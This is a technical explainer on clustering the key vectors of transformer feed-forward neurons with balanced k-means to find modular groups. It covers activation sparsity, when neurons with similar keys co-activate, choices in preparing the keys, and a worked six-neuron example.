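# Clustering the key vectors of feed-forward neurons to find modular groups in a pre-trained transformer

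## Feed-forward neurons, their keys, and the idea of hidden modules

Key clustering sorts the neurons of a trained language model into groups, using only the model's weights. It is applied to transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer, which then processes the vector at each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Researchers cluster keys to find out whether training divides these layers into parts, since their design does not.

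### The layer as a sum over neurons

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The same computation, written neuron by neuron, is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{ff}}\sigma(x\cdot k_i+b_i)\,v_i+c$$

where $d_{ff}$ is the number of neurons. Neuron $i$ consists of a key vector $k_i$, which holds its input weights, and a value vector $v_i$, which holds its output weights. The biases $b_i$ and $c$ are constants that some models leave out. The number $x\cdot k_i+b_i$ is the neuron's pre-activation. The function $\sigma$ turns it into the activation, and the neuron adds its value vector to the layer's output in proportion to that activation. In the original transformer $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative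 ones with zero, so a neuron with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing. To give an idea of scale, the base version of T5, a family of text models from Google on which much of the early work relies, has input vectors of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons in each layer.

Because the layer is a sum over its neurons, shuffling them leaves the output exactly the same, provided each key moves with its bias and value, as *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows. The neurons' contributions can also be added up in batches, so partitioning the layer into clusters does not change the model's behaviour as long as every cluster runs. Nothing in the formula makes one partition better than another. If some partitions are better, the reason must lie in the trained weights and the inputs the model receives.

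### What keys and values respond to

The names "key" and "value" come from a comparison in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) between feed-forward layers and an earlier design, the neural memory. A neural memory compares an input with a list of stored keys and returns a weighted mixture of the stored values. Its formula is the same as the one above, except that a neural memory rescales its weights so that they add up to one.

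Geva and colleagues examined what the keys of a real model respond to, since a likeness between formulas does not show this. They took a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and drew ten keys at random from each layer. For each of these 160 keys, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then searched each set for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the retrieved sentence beginnings fitted some pattern. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. This contrast was typical, with shared wording dominating in layers 1 to 9 and shared topics in the layers above.

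The evidence for values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens and compared the top-ranked token with the one that came after the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small share of neurons. The memory interpretation therefore has decent support for keys, but for values only in the upper layers. Key clustering ignores value vectors, so it can group neurons that respond to the same text but affect the output quite differently.

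There are also reasons for caution about the keys. Only one annotator judged each key, and only on its strongest triggers. Lei (2025), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, points out that people are prone to see patterns in noise. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses automatic benchmarks and newer models to compare ordinary neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into interpretable pieces. On a test of how well simple classifiers can read properties such as sentiment off the features, neurons did nearly as well as sparse autoencoders, scoring 0.827 against 0.846 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.876 against 0.879 in Llama-3.1-8B. But transformers with random weights scored 0.798 and 0.837,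 which suggests that the test is not very demanding.

Each key has an average of 3.6 patterns, so a typical neuron responds to several patterns, and two neurons with similar keys may share only some of them.

### Most neurons are silent on most tokens

In the T5 models, an average input activates only a small fraction of the feed-forward neurons. If they all fired on every token, grouping them by when they fire would be pointless. In the MoEfication paper, Zhang and colleagues counted a neuron as active when its output was above zero. The share of neurons active on an average input ranged from 1.52% in the three-billion-parameter model after pre-training to 5.59% in the 60-million-parameter model after further training on a sentence-comparison task.

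This sparsity develops during training. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) tracked T5-Base from initialization, when about half of the activations were above zero, as expected with random weights. By the end of training, the average was 2.7%, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. Over 409,600 token positions, every neuron in the first encoder layer fired at least occasionally, and about 93.5% of them fired on fewer than one position in ten. This ruled out the explanation that a few neurons account for all the activity while the rest are dead. Different tokens activate different neurons, which is why it is worth searching for groups.

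Sparse activation is necessary for clusters that fire selectively, but it does not show that there are any clusters. Li and colleagues also trained an image model on randomly assigned labels, which had no meaning around which the neurons could organise themselves. Every layer still ended up with fewer than 10% of its neurons active. They suspect that the sparsity comes from the training process itself.

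The T5 percentages do not hold for every model. In the Wikipedia model of Geva and colleagues, a typical input activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer. BERT, another early language model, uses GELU, which gives small non-zero outputs where ReLU gives zero. Zhang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU and trained the model for 400 more steps so that it could adjust. Over 80% of inputs then activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

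Most recent language models combine smooth activation functions with gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron has two input weight vectors whose outputs are multiplied. Activations in these models are rarely exactly zero, so researchers measure how many they can set to zero before the model gets noticeably worse. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, zeroed the smallest activations for each token and measured how many they could remove while the model kept 99% of its accuracy. The limit was 52% of neuron activations for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Gemma3-27B. Larger models tended to tolerate more, though the limit varied a good deal from task to task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, similarly found that keeping only the largest 30% of activations raised perplexity (a measure of how badly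 a model predicts text) by less than 3% in most of the models they tried.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the T5 figures, because one kind of study counts exact zeros and the other measures tolerance for error. Still, the change matters when grouping neurons by joint firing. If two unrelated neurons each fire on 2% of tokens, they will fire together on 0.04% of tokens, so a pair that does so on 1% stands out. If each fires on half of all tokens, unrelated neurons will fire together on a quarter of them, and a real link is much harder to see. In a model with smooth or gated activations, one also has to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as firing.

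### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router. The router scores every expert for each token, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is the sum of their outputs, usually weighted by the scores. A model can therefore have many parameters but use only a small share of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an example given in *DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026), has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion per token; each of its expert layers runs 8 of its 128 experts. Designers normally divide the layer into experts before training. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, observe that an ordinary feed-forward layer already resembles such a mixture if the values are treated as the experts and the keys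 as the router. A natural extension is to group neurons into larger experts after training, without changing the weights.

When the model skips some of these experts, the error in the layer's output is the sum of the contributions from the neurons it did not run. With ReLU, inactive neurons contribute nothing, so skipping them adds no error. The MoEfication paper illustrates this with a layer of four neurons, two of which fire on a given input. If those two belong to the same expert, the model can skip the other expert and produce the same output. If they belong to different experts, it has to run both or accept an error. For this purpose, a good partition packs the neurons active on a token into as few experts as possible.

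### Three meanings of "modular"

Nothing described so far is a module in the everyday sense, and the term is confusing in this literature because it has at least three meanings.

The weakest criterion is co-activation, meaning that the neurons of a group tend to fire on the same tokens. Recorded activations are enough to check this, but they do not show what the neurons are for, and a set of neurons that fire on almost every token would also meet the criterion.

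A module can also mean a group of neurons that share a function, such as telling two senses of a word apart or recalling facts of a certain kind. Shared function and co-activation don't always coincide. For example, if two neurons help a model recall capital cities, but one responds to France and the other to Japan, they share a function but might rarely fire together. Conversely, two neurons that respond to the same trigger can have value vectors that push the output in opposite directions.

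In the most demanding sense, a part of a model is a module if it is separable, meaning that removing it eliminates its function but leaves the rest of the model working as before. Testing this requires measuring the damage both to that function and to everything else. A group can easily meet the first condition and fail the second, for instance if it contains neurons on which the whole model depends.

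Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, take their definition from neuroscience. They call a network modular if its neurons specialise in particular functions and neurons with the same function sit together in a group on which that function relies. This definition combines shared function with some separability, so they disturb or remove groups of neurons as well as observing them. Qiu and colleagues use the word far more narrowly. In the preliminaries of their paper, which introduced EMoE (Emergent Mixture-of-Experts), they say that "modularity" will refer to the co-activation of neurons, and this is what they mean by unlocking a model's emergent modularity. Their definition does not include shared function, although a reader could confuse the two meanings because the paper's introduction cites the 2023 empirical finding that neurons with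 similar functions usually fire together.

### How the method came about

Researchers looked for modules that nobody designed in other neural networks before they looked for them in transformers. Zhang and colleagues (2023) cite several studies that found such modules in convolutional networks, which process images, and in LSTMs, an older kind of network for text.

Work on finding modules in feed-forward layers began with MoEfication in 2021, whose main practical aim was to save computation. Few neurons in these layers fire on any given input. MoEfication compared this to the human brain, with its functional regions, and asked whether a trained layer also divides into parts that a model could run selectively. It proposed two ways to find these parts. One clusters the key vectors with balanced k-means, which makes all groups the same size. The other records which neurons fire together on training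 data, links them in a graph, and cuts the graph where the links are weak. MoEfication justified clustering keys in a single sentence, which appealed to the intuition that neurons with similar vectors will be active simultaneously. Its main experiments used the graph method.

Two years later, a team with several of the same members, again led by Zhengyan Zhang, used MoEfication's method of grouping neurons in a 2023 paper on emergent modularity. This time they left the model's computation unchanged, with every neuron running. They wanted to learn whether the groups matched functions and at what stage of pre-training the groups formed, rather than to make the model faster.

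Later in 2023, the EMoE paper made key clustering the main way of exposing modules. Qiu and colleagues wanted to bring out structure that a model already had, and they worried that additional parameters, training or data would introduce their own biases. Avoiding these additions excludes a trained router and the co-activation graph, which needs data. They clustered the keys, scored each cluster using its average key, and fine-tuned the resulting model, hoping it would generalise better than an ordinary one.

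Much of the recent work on converting trained models into mixtures of experts uses methods other than key clustering. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, group neurons by their recorded activations across many tasks, and make the neurons that are active on all of them into an expert that always runs. Bamba and colleagues learn the grouping by training, and argue that input weights and recorded activations are both proxies that ignore what a neuron adds to the output. Yu, Li and colleagues, in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, describe how these models organise functions into modules as largely unexplored. Key clustering has the advantage of needing no data and no training, but it depends entirely on the assumption, which MoEfication presented as an intuition, that neurons with similar keys respond to similar inputs.

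## Why neurons with similar keys should fire together, and when they do not

Qiu and colleagues used the layer's formula to justify grouping neurons by their keys. The formula connects similar keys with joint firing, but only loosely. Similar keys limit how far two neurons' pre-activations can differ on a given input. How often the neurons fire together also depends on which inputs the model receives, and the keys do not contain that information.

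### A bound from the distance between keys

Take two neurons with keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ and biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, and write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for their pre-activations. On an input $x$, these differ by $x\cdot(k_1-k_2)+(b_1-b_2)$. An inner product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$|h_1-h_2|\;\le\;\|x\|\,\|k_1-k_2\|+|b_1-b_2|$$

For any input, if the first neuron's pre-activation is larger than the right-hand side, the second neuron's must be positive, and with ReLU both fire.

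In practice the guarantee is weak. Most transformers normalise a vector before it enters the feed-forward layer, which gives it a length of about $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ coordinates, apart from a learned rescaling. With 768 coordinates that is 27.7. If two keys have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 (the cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles), the distance between them is 0.45, so their pre-activations can differ by up to 12.4. But if inputs point in all directions equally often, a typical pre-activation for such a key is only about 1, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the pre-activation is about a dozen times larger than that. The bound allows for the worst case, an input that lies along the difference between the two keys. Hardly any input does so in 768 dimensions, and the typical gap between the two pre-activations is about 0.45.

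The bound also does not cover some pairs that always fire together. Without biases, neurons with keys $k$ and $3k$ fire on exactly the same inputs, even though their keys are far apart. This is because a key's direction determines whether the neuron fires, while its length only affects how strongly.

### When inputs point in all directions equally often

For a more useful estimate, suppose that neither neuron has a bias and that no input direction is more common than any other. Only the part of the input that lies in the plane of the two keys affects either neuron. Within that plane, a neuron fires when the input is less than 90° from its key, which covers half a circle. If the angle between the keys is $\theta$ (in radians), the two half-circles overlap in an arc of $\pi-\theta$. When one neuron fires, the other therefore fires with probability

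$$P=\frac{\pi-\theta}{\pi}=1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

A cosine of 0.1 gives 53%, barely above the 50% for unrelated neurons. A cosine of 0.5 gives 67%, and 0.9 gives 86%.

In this idealised case every neuron fires on half of all inputs, whereas neurons in a trained T5 model fire on a few percent. A firing threshold above zero, or equivalently a negative bias, makes the neurons more selective. There is then no equally simple formula for the probability, but it is easy to compute numerically if the pre-activations follow a normal distribution, as they very nearly do for evenly spread inputs in many dimensions. The last column of the table uses a threshold 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, so each neuron fires on 2% of inputs.

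| Cosine between keys | Angle | Chance that the second neuron fires when the first does, if each fires on 50% of inputs | The same, if each fires on 2% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 84° | 53% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 86% | 58% |

With the threshold, when the keys of two neurons have a cosine of 0.5, the second neuron fires on only 17% of the inputs that activate the first. This is still more than eight times the rate for unrelated neurons, compared with 1.3 times when there is no threshold. Even at a cosine of 0.9, which is very high for two different neurons, the second fails to fire on 42% of the inputs that activate the first. Selective neurons clustered by similar keys will therefore rarely all fire on the same input.

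Thresholds can also differ between neurons. If two neurons have identical keys but one fires on 2% of inputs and the other on 20%, the second fires whenever the first does, but the first fires on only a tenth of the inputs that activate the second. Clustering the keys treats the two as interchangeable because it ignores the biases, which set the thresholds.

### When some directions vary more than others

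Inputs to a real layer vary much more in some directions than in others. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records this variation, and the correlation between two pre-activations is

$$\rho=\frac{k_1^{\top}\Sigma\,k_2}{\sqrt{(k_1^{\top}\Sigma\,k_1)(k_2^{\top}\Sigma\,k_2)}}$$

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the keys. Otherwise, directions in which the inputs vary more have a greater effect on $\rho$. For normally distributed inputs with a mean of zero, the angle formula still works if $\rho$ replaces the cosine.

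Two neurons can have orthogonal keys and still have strongly correlated pre-activations. For example, let $k_1=(1,1)$ and $k_2=(1,-1)$, and let the inputs have covariance $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$. The cosine between the keys is zero. But $k_1^{\top}\Sigma k_2=9-1=8$, and each pre-activation has a variance of $9+1=10$, so the correlation is 0.8. The correlation is high because both pre-activations depend mostly on the first coordinate, which the two keys weight equally. With normally distributed inputs and no threshold, each neuron fires on 80% of the inputs that activate the other. If a threshold limits each neuron to 2% of inputs, it still fires on 42% of the inputs that activate the other, which is 21 times chance. A method that uses only the angle between the keys would treat these neurons as unrelated.

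Neurons with similar keys can also have uncorrelated pre-activations. The keys $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.8, but if the first and second input coordinates have variances 1 and 9, the pre-activations have zero correlation. The keys agree in the first coordinate, where the inputs vary much less than in the second.

In high dimensions, a dominant input direction can correlate two neurons' pre-activations even when each key has only a small component along it. Suppose that one direction carries half of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional input, and that two orthogonal keys each have an average-sized component along it, 1/64 of their length. Their pre-activations will have a correlation of about 0.5 if the components have the same sign, and about −0.5 if the signs differ.

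A nonzero average input $\mu$ also affects when neurons fire, because it adds the same amount, $\mu\cdot k$, to a neuron's pre-activation on every token, as a bias would. T5's feed-forward layers have no biases, so if their inputs were symmetric around zero, every neuron would fire on half of them. The low firing rates of trained T5 models must therefore come from inputs that are not symmetric around zero.

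### How uneven the inputs are in trained models

Uneven inputs are common in transformers. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review many findings that token vectors crowd into a narrow cone, with high cosines even between unrelated pieces of text. They also note that some of the conclusions depend on fragile measures. For key clustering, it matters a great deal where in the model the vectors were measured, and whether the measurement captured an offset shared by all the vectors or variation among them.

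The first token's vector can grow very large in a transformer's middle layers, but this has little bearing on feed-forward neurons, because normalisation brings the token vectors back to similar lengths before the feed-forward layer receives them. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the vectors before normalisation. They found that in the middle layers of six models, the first token's vector grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its earlier size, so a single direction dominates the whole set of token vectors. When they removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to that token in LLaMA3 8B, the effect disappeared. After normalisation, the first token no longer dominates the set.

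Normalisation does not remove a direction that most tokens share. *OrthoRank* (2025) tracked normalised vectors in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The first token's direction stayed almost fixed from layer to layer, and the other tokens gradually turned towards it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the final token vectors of different prompts and found average cosines of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. If the vectors have equal length, the shared offset makes up about a fifth of the squared length in the Llama and Mistral models and about four fifths in the Pythia model. This offset shifts every neuron's effective threshold but does not enter $\Sigma$.

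The variation around the average is also concentrated. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the updates that a Llama layer adds to the token vectors fall mostly within 500 to 800 of the 4,096 available dimensions. In *Metis*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that 3.15% of the components dominated the activations in a late feed-forward layer of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model. They set the cut-off where the curve of component sizes bends most sharply, so the percentage does not show how much of the variation those components carry. They also did not subtract the average, so part of the concentration may be the shared offset.

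The most direct evidence comes from *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026), which subtracted the average pre-activations and computed their covariance. The entries of this covariance matrix are exactly $k_i^{\top}\Sigma k_j$ for every pair of neurons in a layer. In a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on Python code, most of the variance lay in a few leading directions. One of the paper's measures, the participation ratio, estimates how many directions effectively share the variance. If all neurons in a layer vary equally, the average squared correlation between them is one divided by this ratio. A ratio of 100 would then mean typical correlations of about 0.1, positive or negative, which is roughly three times what random keys would produce if the inputs varied equally in all 768 dimensions.

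The degree of concentration also depends on how the model was trained. In Jha and Reagen's GPT-2 models with 350 million parameters, the pre-activations in the early layers collapsed onto a few directions when the models were trained with AdamW, a widely used optimiser. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the pre-activations stayed spread almost evenly across directions. A model trained with Muon should therefore have fewer correlations that the angles between keys don't reveal.

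Some of the unevenness is visible in the weights. After normalisation, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and in Llama-3.2-1B some of these numbers are close to zero. *WaterSIC* (2026), a paper on compressing model weights, lists seven coordinates at the input of the first feed-forward layer whose standard deviation is below 1% of the average. Two keys that are similar mainly in those coordinates share little that affects when they fire. Multiplying each key's coordinates by the same learned numbers before comparing keys would correct for this without any data, but it would not account for variation that comes from the text itself.

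### How similar the keys are

Two random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Their cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. If the 3,072 keys in a layer of T5-Base were random, the highest cosine among all 4.7 million pairs would be a little under 0.2. So if two keys have a cosine of 0.5, something in training must have made them alike. A cosine of 0.03 is typical of unrelated keys, but the neurons may still fire together for the reasons above.

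*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for each neuron's closest match by input weights in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M. Very few neurons were literal duplicates, but many behaved nearly identically. For example, several fired on the same word, and 105 responded to the token that marks the start of a text. Some neurons that fired on the same word reacted differently to variants of it, such as a capitalised form or the same letters inside a longer word.

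The study suggests several reasons for this redundancy and argues that two are more likely because duplicate weights are rare. The neurons may share a common trigger but each respond to a different set of rarer ones, as expected under superposition, in which a model packs more features into a layer than it has neurons. Or they may compute the same thing with independent errors, which average out. In either case, neurons can fire together on their main trigger without having nearly identical keys. However, the study used small models without gates and chose examples that were easy to interpret, so these examples do not show how common such groups are among all neurons.

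In the gated layers of newer models, every neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector and an up vector, so "similar keys" is ambiguous. Only the gate vector's product with the input goes through the non-linear function. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found that the cosine between a neuron's two input vectors is mostly near zero, with many exceptions in almost every layer. Two neurons can therefore have similar gate vectors but unrelated up vectors, or the reverse.

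The gate vector appears to be the better choice for predicting when a neuron fires. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sampled 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the inputs that strongly activate a neuron align mainly with its gate vector. But the sign of the activation is set by the up vector's product with the input, which was positive about as often as negative in the one neuron the paper plots in detail. Clustering gate vectors may therefore group two neurons that are strongly active on the same tokens, even though one adds its value vector to the output and the other subtracts its own.

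### Why similar keys are better evidence than dissimilar ones

Uneven inputs can mislead in both directions, but they do not do so equally. Suppose that two keys have cosine $c$ and otherwise point in random directions relative to the inputs' dominant directions. The correlation between their pre-activations then scatters around $c$ with a standard deviation of roughly

$$\frac{1-c^2}{\sqrt{D}}$$

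where $D$ is the participation ratio of the inputs. If the inputs effectively vary in 25 directions, this is 0.2 for keys at right angles but only 0.04 for keys with a cosine of 0.9. Correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 would then be fairly common among pairs with unrelated keys, while pairs with very similar keys would almost always be strongly correlated. The reason is that similar keys differ by a short vector, and the inputs would have to vary mainly along that vector to separate them. With keys at right angles, any strong direction that both keys contain is enough to link the neurons.

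Trained keys are not random, but training probably makes neurons with similar keys more likely to fire together. In plain gradient descent, each update to a ReLU neuron's key is a combination of the inputs on which that neuron fired. Keys that grew alike during training probably did so in response to similar inputs, which makes an accidental resemblance, like that of $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ above, less likely. The argument is weaker for optimisers such as AdamW, which adjust the step size for each coordinate separately and so enlarge changes along coordinates that barely vary.

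A high cosine between two keys is therefore strong evidence that the neurons tend to fire together, at least if their thresholds are similar, but a low cosine is only weak evidence that they do not. Nearly all pairs of keys in a layer probably have low cosines, so key clustering is likely to miss many neurons that belong together, and it has little evidence for assigning a neuron that has no close neighbours. Clustering recorded activations instead, as Zhao and colleagues do, would find neurons that fire together despite low cosines, but only for the kinds of text in the recording.

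## How to run the clustering

Clustering the keys involves choosing a layer, extracting its keys, deciding how to scale them, choosing the number of clusters, running balanced k-means, and reordering the neurons so that each cluster forms a block. Published studies differ on most of these steps and do not always report their choices.

### Choosing the layer and extracting the keys

Each layer needs its own clustering because neurons in different layers receive different input vectors. The MoEfication code clusters all 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers of T5-Base. EMoE usually splits only one or two layers near the end of the model, because Qiu and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked less well when they converted too many layers.

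Papers usually write the keys as the columns of the first weight matrix. PyTorch's ordinary linear layer stores one key per row, but a widely used version of GPT-2 stores them as columns. Clustering along the wrong axis would group input coordinates instead of neurons. To rule this out, one can check that the number of vectors equals the number of neurons (3,072 in T5-Base).

### Raw or unit-length keys

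K-means compares vectors by squared distance, which depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Suppose three neurons without biases have keys (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (1, 0). The first and third fire on exactly the same inputs, but the squared distance between their keys is 0.81. The first and second have keys at right angles, but the squared distance between them is only 0.02, so clustering the raw keys would pair the first neuron with the second instead of the third. Dividing every key by its length before clustering changes these squared distances to 0 and 2. The squared distance between unit-length keys at an angle $\theta$ is $2-2\cos\theta$, which depends only on their directions.

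With ReLU, the length of a key is partly arbitrary, because multiplying a neuron's key and bias by 3 and dividing its value vector by 3 leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. Clustering raw keys can therefore give different partitions for two layers that compute the same function.

The code that Zhang and colleagues released for MoEfication scales every key to unit length before clustering. Their paper does not mention this step, so a reader who follows its description will cluster raw keys and may get different groups.

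### Normalisation weights and biases

As the previous section explained, most models multiply each coordinate of the normalised vector by a learned number just before the feed-forward layer. Some also add a learned constant. If $z$ is the normalised vector, $g$ the learned multipliers and $\beta$ the constants, the key's inner product with the input is

$$k\cdot x=\sum_j (g_jk_j)\,z_j+k\cdot\beta$$

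The neuron therefore acts on $z$ as if its key had coordinates $g_jk_j$ and its bias were larger by $k\cdot\beta$. Folding the multipliers into the keys can change which neurons look similar. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but with multipliers of 1 and 0.1 they become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Folding has to come before scaling the keys to unit length. The MoEfication code skips folding and clusters the keys as stored.

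The normalisation in BERT and GPT-2 also makes the coordinates of $z$ sum to zero. Adding the same number to every coordinate of a folded key then has no effect on the neuron, so you can subtract the key's average coordinate before comparing keys. This subtraction would be wrong for T5 and Llama, which do not centre their vectors.

A similar question is whether to include each neuron's bias in the clustering. Zhang and colleagues avoided it because T5's feed-forward layers have no biases and their ReLU version of BERT drops the ones added before the activation function. D2DMoE, the method in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024), moves each bias along with its neuron but clusters only the weights, so differences in threshold do not affect the grouping.

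A simple remedy is to add the bias to the key as an extra coordinate. If the coordinates of $z$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, the average squared difference between two neurons' pre-activations is

$$\|k_1-k_2\|^2+(b_1-b_2)^2$$

This equals the squared distance between the extended vectors, so the bias needs no special weighting. Scaling the extended vectors to unit length makes the comparison depend only on when neurons fire, not how strongly.

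### Balanced k-means step by step

Ordinary k-means starts with a set of centres, for example keys drawn at random, and repeats two steps. It assigns each key to the nearest centre, and then moves each centre to the mean of the keys assigned to it. It stops when the centres no longer move. The quantity it tries to minimise is the squared error

$$E=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i\in C_j}\|k_i-c_j\|^2$$

where $m$ is the number of clusters, $C_j$ the set of neurons in cluster $j$, and $c_j$ its centre. Nothing in this procedure controls how large the clusters become.

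*Balanced K-Means for Clustering* (Malinen and Fränti, 2014), which MoEfication and EMoE cite for their clustering, changes only the assignment step of k-means. With $n$ keys and $m$ clusters, each cluster has $n/m$ slots, and each slot takes one key. If $n$ is not divisible by $m$, some clusters have one more slot than others. The keys are matched to slots so that the total squared distance from each key to its cluster's centre is as small as possible. This is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. The centres then move to the new means, which changes the distances, and the two steps repeat.

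Neither step can increase the error, and the number of possible partitions is finite, so the procedure always stops. But it may stop at a local optimum, and a different starting point might have led to a better partition.

Fixing the cluster sizes also changes how the length of a key affects the assignment. The total squared distance is the sum of the squared lengths of the keys and of their assigned centres, minus twice the inner products between keys and centres. With equal cluster sizes, the squared lengths add up to the same total for every assignment, so the assignment step only maximises the total inner product. A key twice as long counts twice as much in that total, so with raw keys, the long ones largely determine the assignment and the short ones fill the remaining slots. This is another reason to scale the keys to unit length.

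Exact assignment is slow because the running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of keys. On a desktop computer, Malinen and Fränti's program took 47 seconds for 1,000 points and an hour and 40 minutes for 5,000. At that rate, one layer of T5-Base would take about 23 minutes, and one layer of Mistral 7B, with 14,336 neurons, about 39 hours. *Fixed-size k-means* (Malinen, Järviö and Fränti, 2025) extends the method to clusters of any preset sizes and puts its practical limit at about 5,000 points.

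Researchers therefore often use other programs. The MoEfication paper links to Same-Size-K-Means, but its released code calls a different library, *k-means-constrained*. According to its Ecosyste.ms entry, this library accepts a minimum and a maximum size for each cluster, and the MoEfication code sets both to the same number. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues added a faster version that runs ordinary k-means on a graphics processor and then balances the clusters with an auction algorithm. In the auction, clusters bid for keys, and the price of a contested key rises. After a set number of rounds, the program switches to a quicker approximation.

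Greedy methods are simpler still. ELKI's *Same-size k-Means Variation*, a tutorial for a data-mining toolkit, builds its starting partition by first placing the points for which a bad assignment would be worst. Each point goes to its best cluster until that cluster is full. According to the tutorial, the result is not optimal, particularly for the last cluster, which gets the leftover points. Malinen and colleagues note that greedy assignment also removes the guarantee that the algorithm converges. Two studies that report "balanced k-means" may therefore have used procedures of quite different quality.

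### An example with six neurons

Suppose a layer has two-dimensional inputs and six neurons without biases, and we want two clusters. The table lists the keys. Neurons 1 to 4 have keys near the first axis, and neurons 5 and 6 have keys near the second. Ordinary k-means gives the clusters {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, with a squared error of 0.23.

Balanced k-means has to make two clusters of three. Suppose that the centres start at the keys of neurons 1 and 5.

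| Neuron | Key | Squared distance to (1, 0) | Squared distance to (0, 1) | Extra cost of the second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| 3 | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.05 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 6 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.62 | 0.02 | −1.60 |

Neurons 5 and 6 go to the second cluster, which leaves one slot. Neuron 4 fills it at the lowest extra cost, so the partition is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The centres move to about (0.93, 0) and (0.30, 0.77), the next assignment is the same, and the algorithm stops. With only two clusters, sorting the neurons by the last column is enough. With more, placing one neuron can displace another, which can displace a third, so the general problem needs the Hungarian algorithm.

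The squared error is now 0.67, almost three times as high. Neuron 4 is 0.62 away from its own centre but only 0.42 away from the centre of the first cluster. Its key has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with neuron 2's key, but only 0.45 and 0.54 with those of neurons 5 and 6. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, neuron 2 fires on 92% of the inputs that activate neuron 4, while neurons 5 and 6 fire on 65% and 68% of them. Neuron 4 is in the second cluster only because the clusters have to be the same size. Scaling the keys to unit length does not change either partition.

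### What the constraint is for

MoEfication makes all clusters the same size so that the experts run efficiently in parallel. Nothing in the feed-forward layer's formula implies that groups of related neurons are equally large. Balanced k-means has to split natural groups that are larger than the chosen size and fill out smaller ones with other neurons.

The effect of balancing on error depends on the data. Malinen and Fränti ran balanced and ordinary k-means 100 times on 500 artificial points, asking for 15 clusters. The best balanced partition had an error of 3.48, which was 37% higher than the best ordinary partition's 2.54. But ordinary k-means varied much more between runs, and its average error was higher (4.21 against 3.73).

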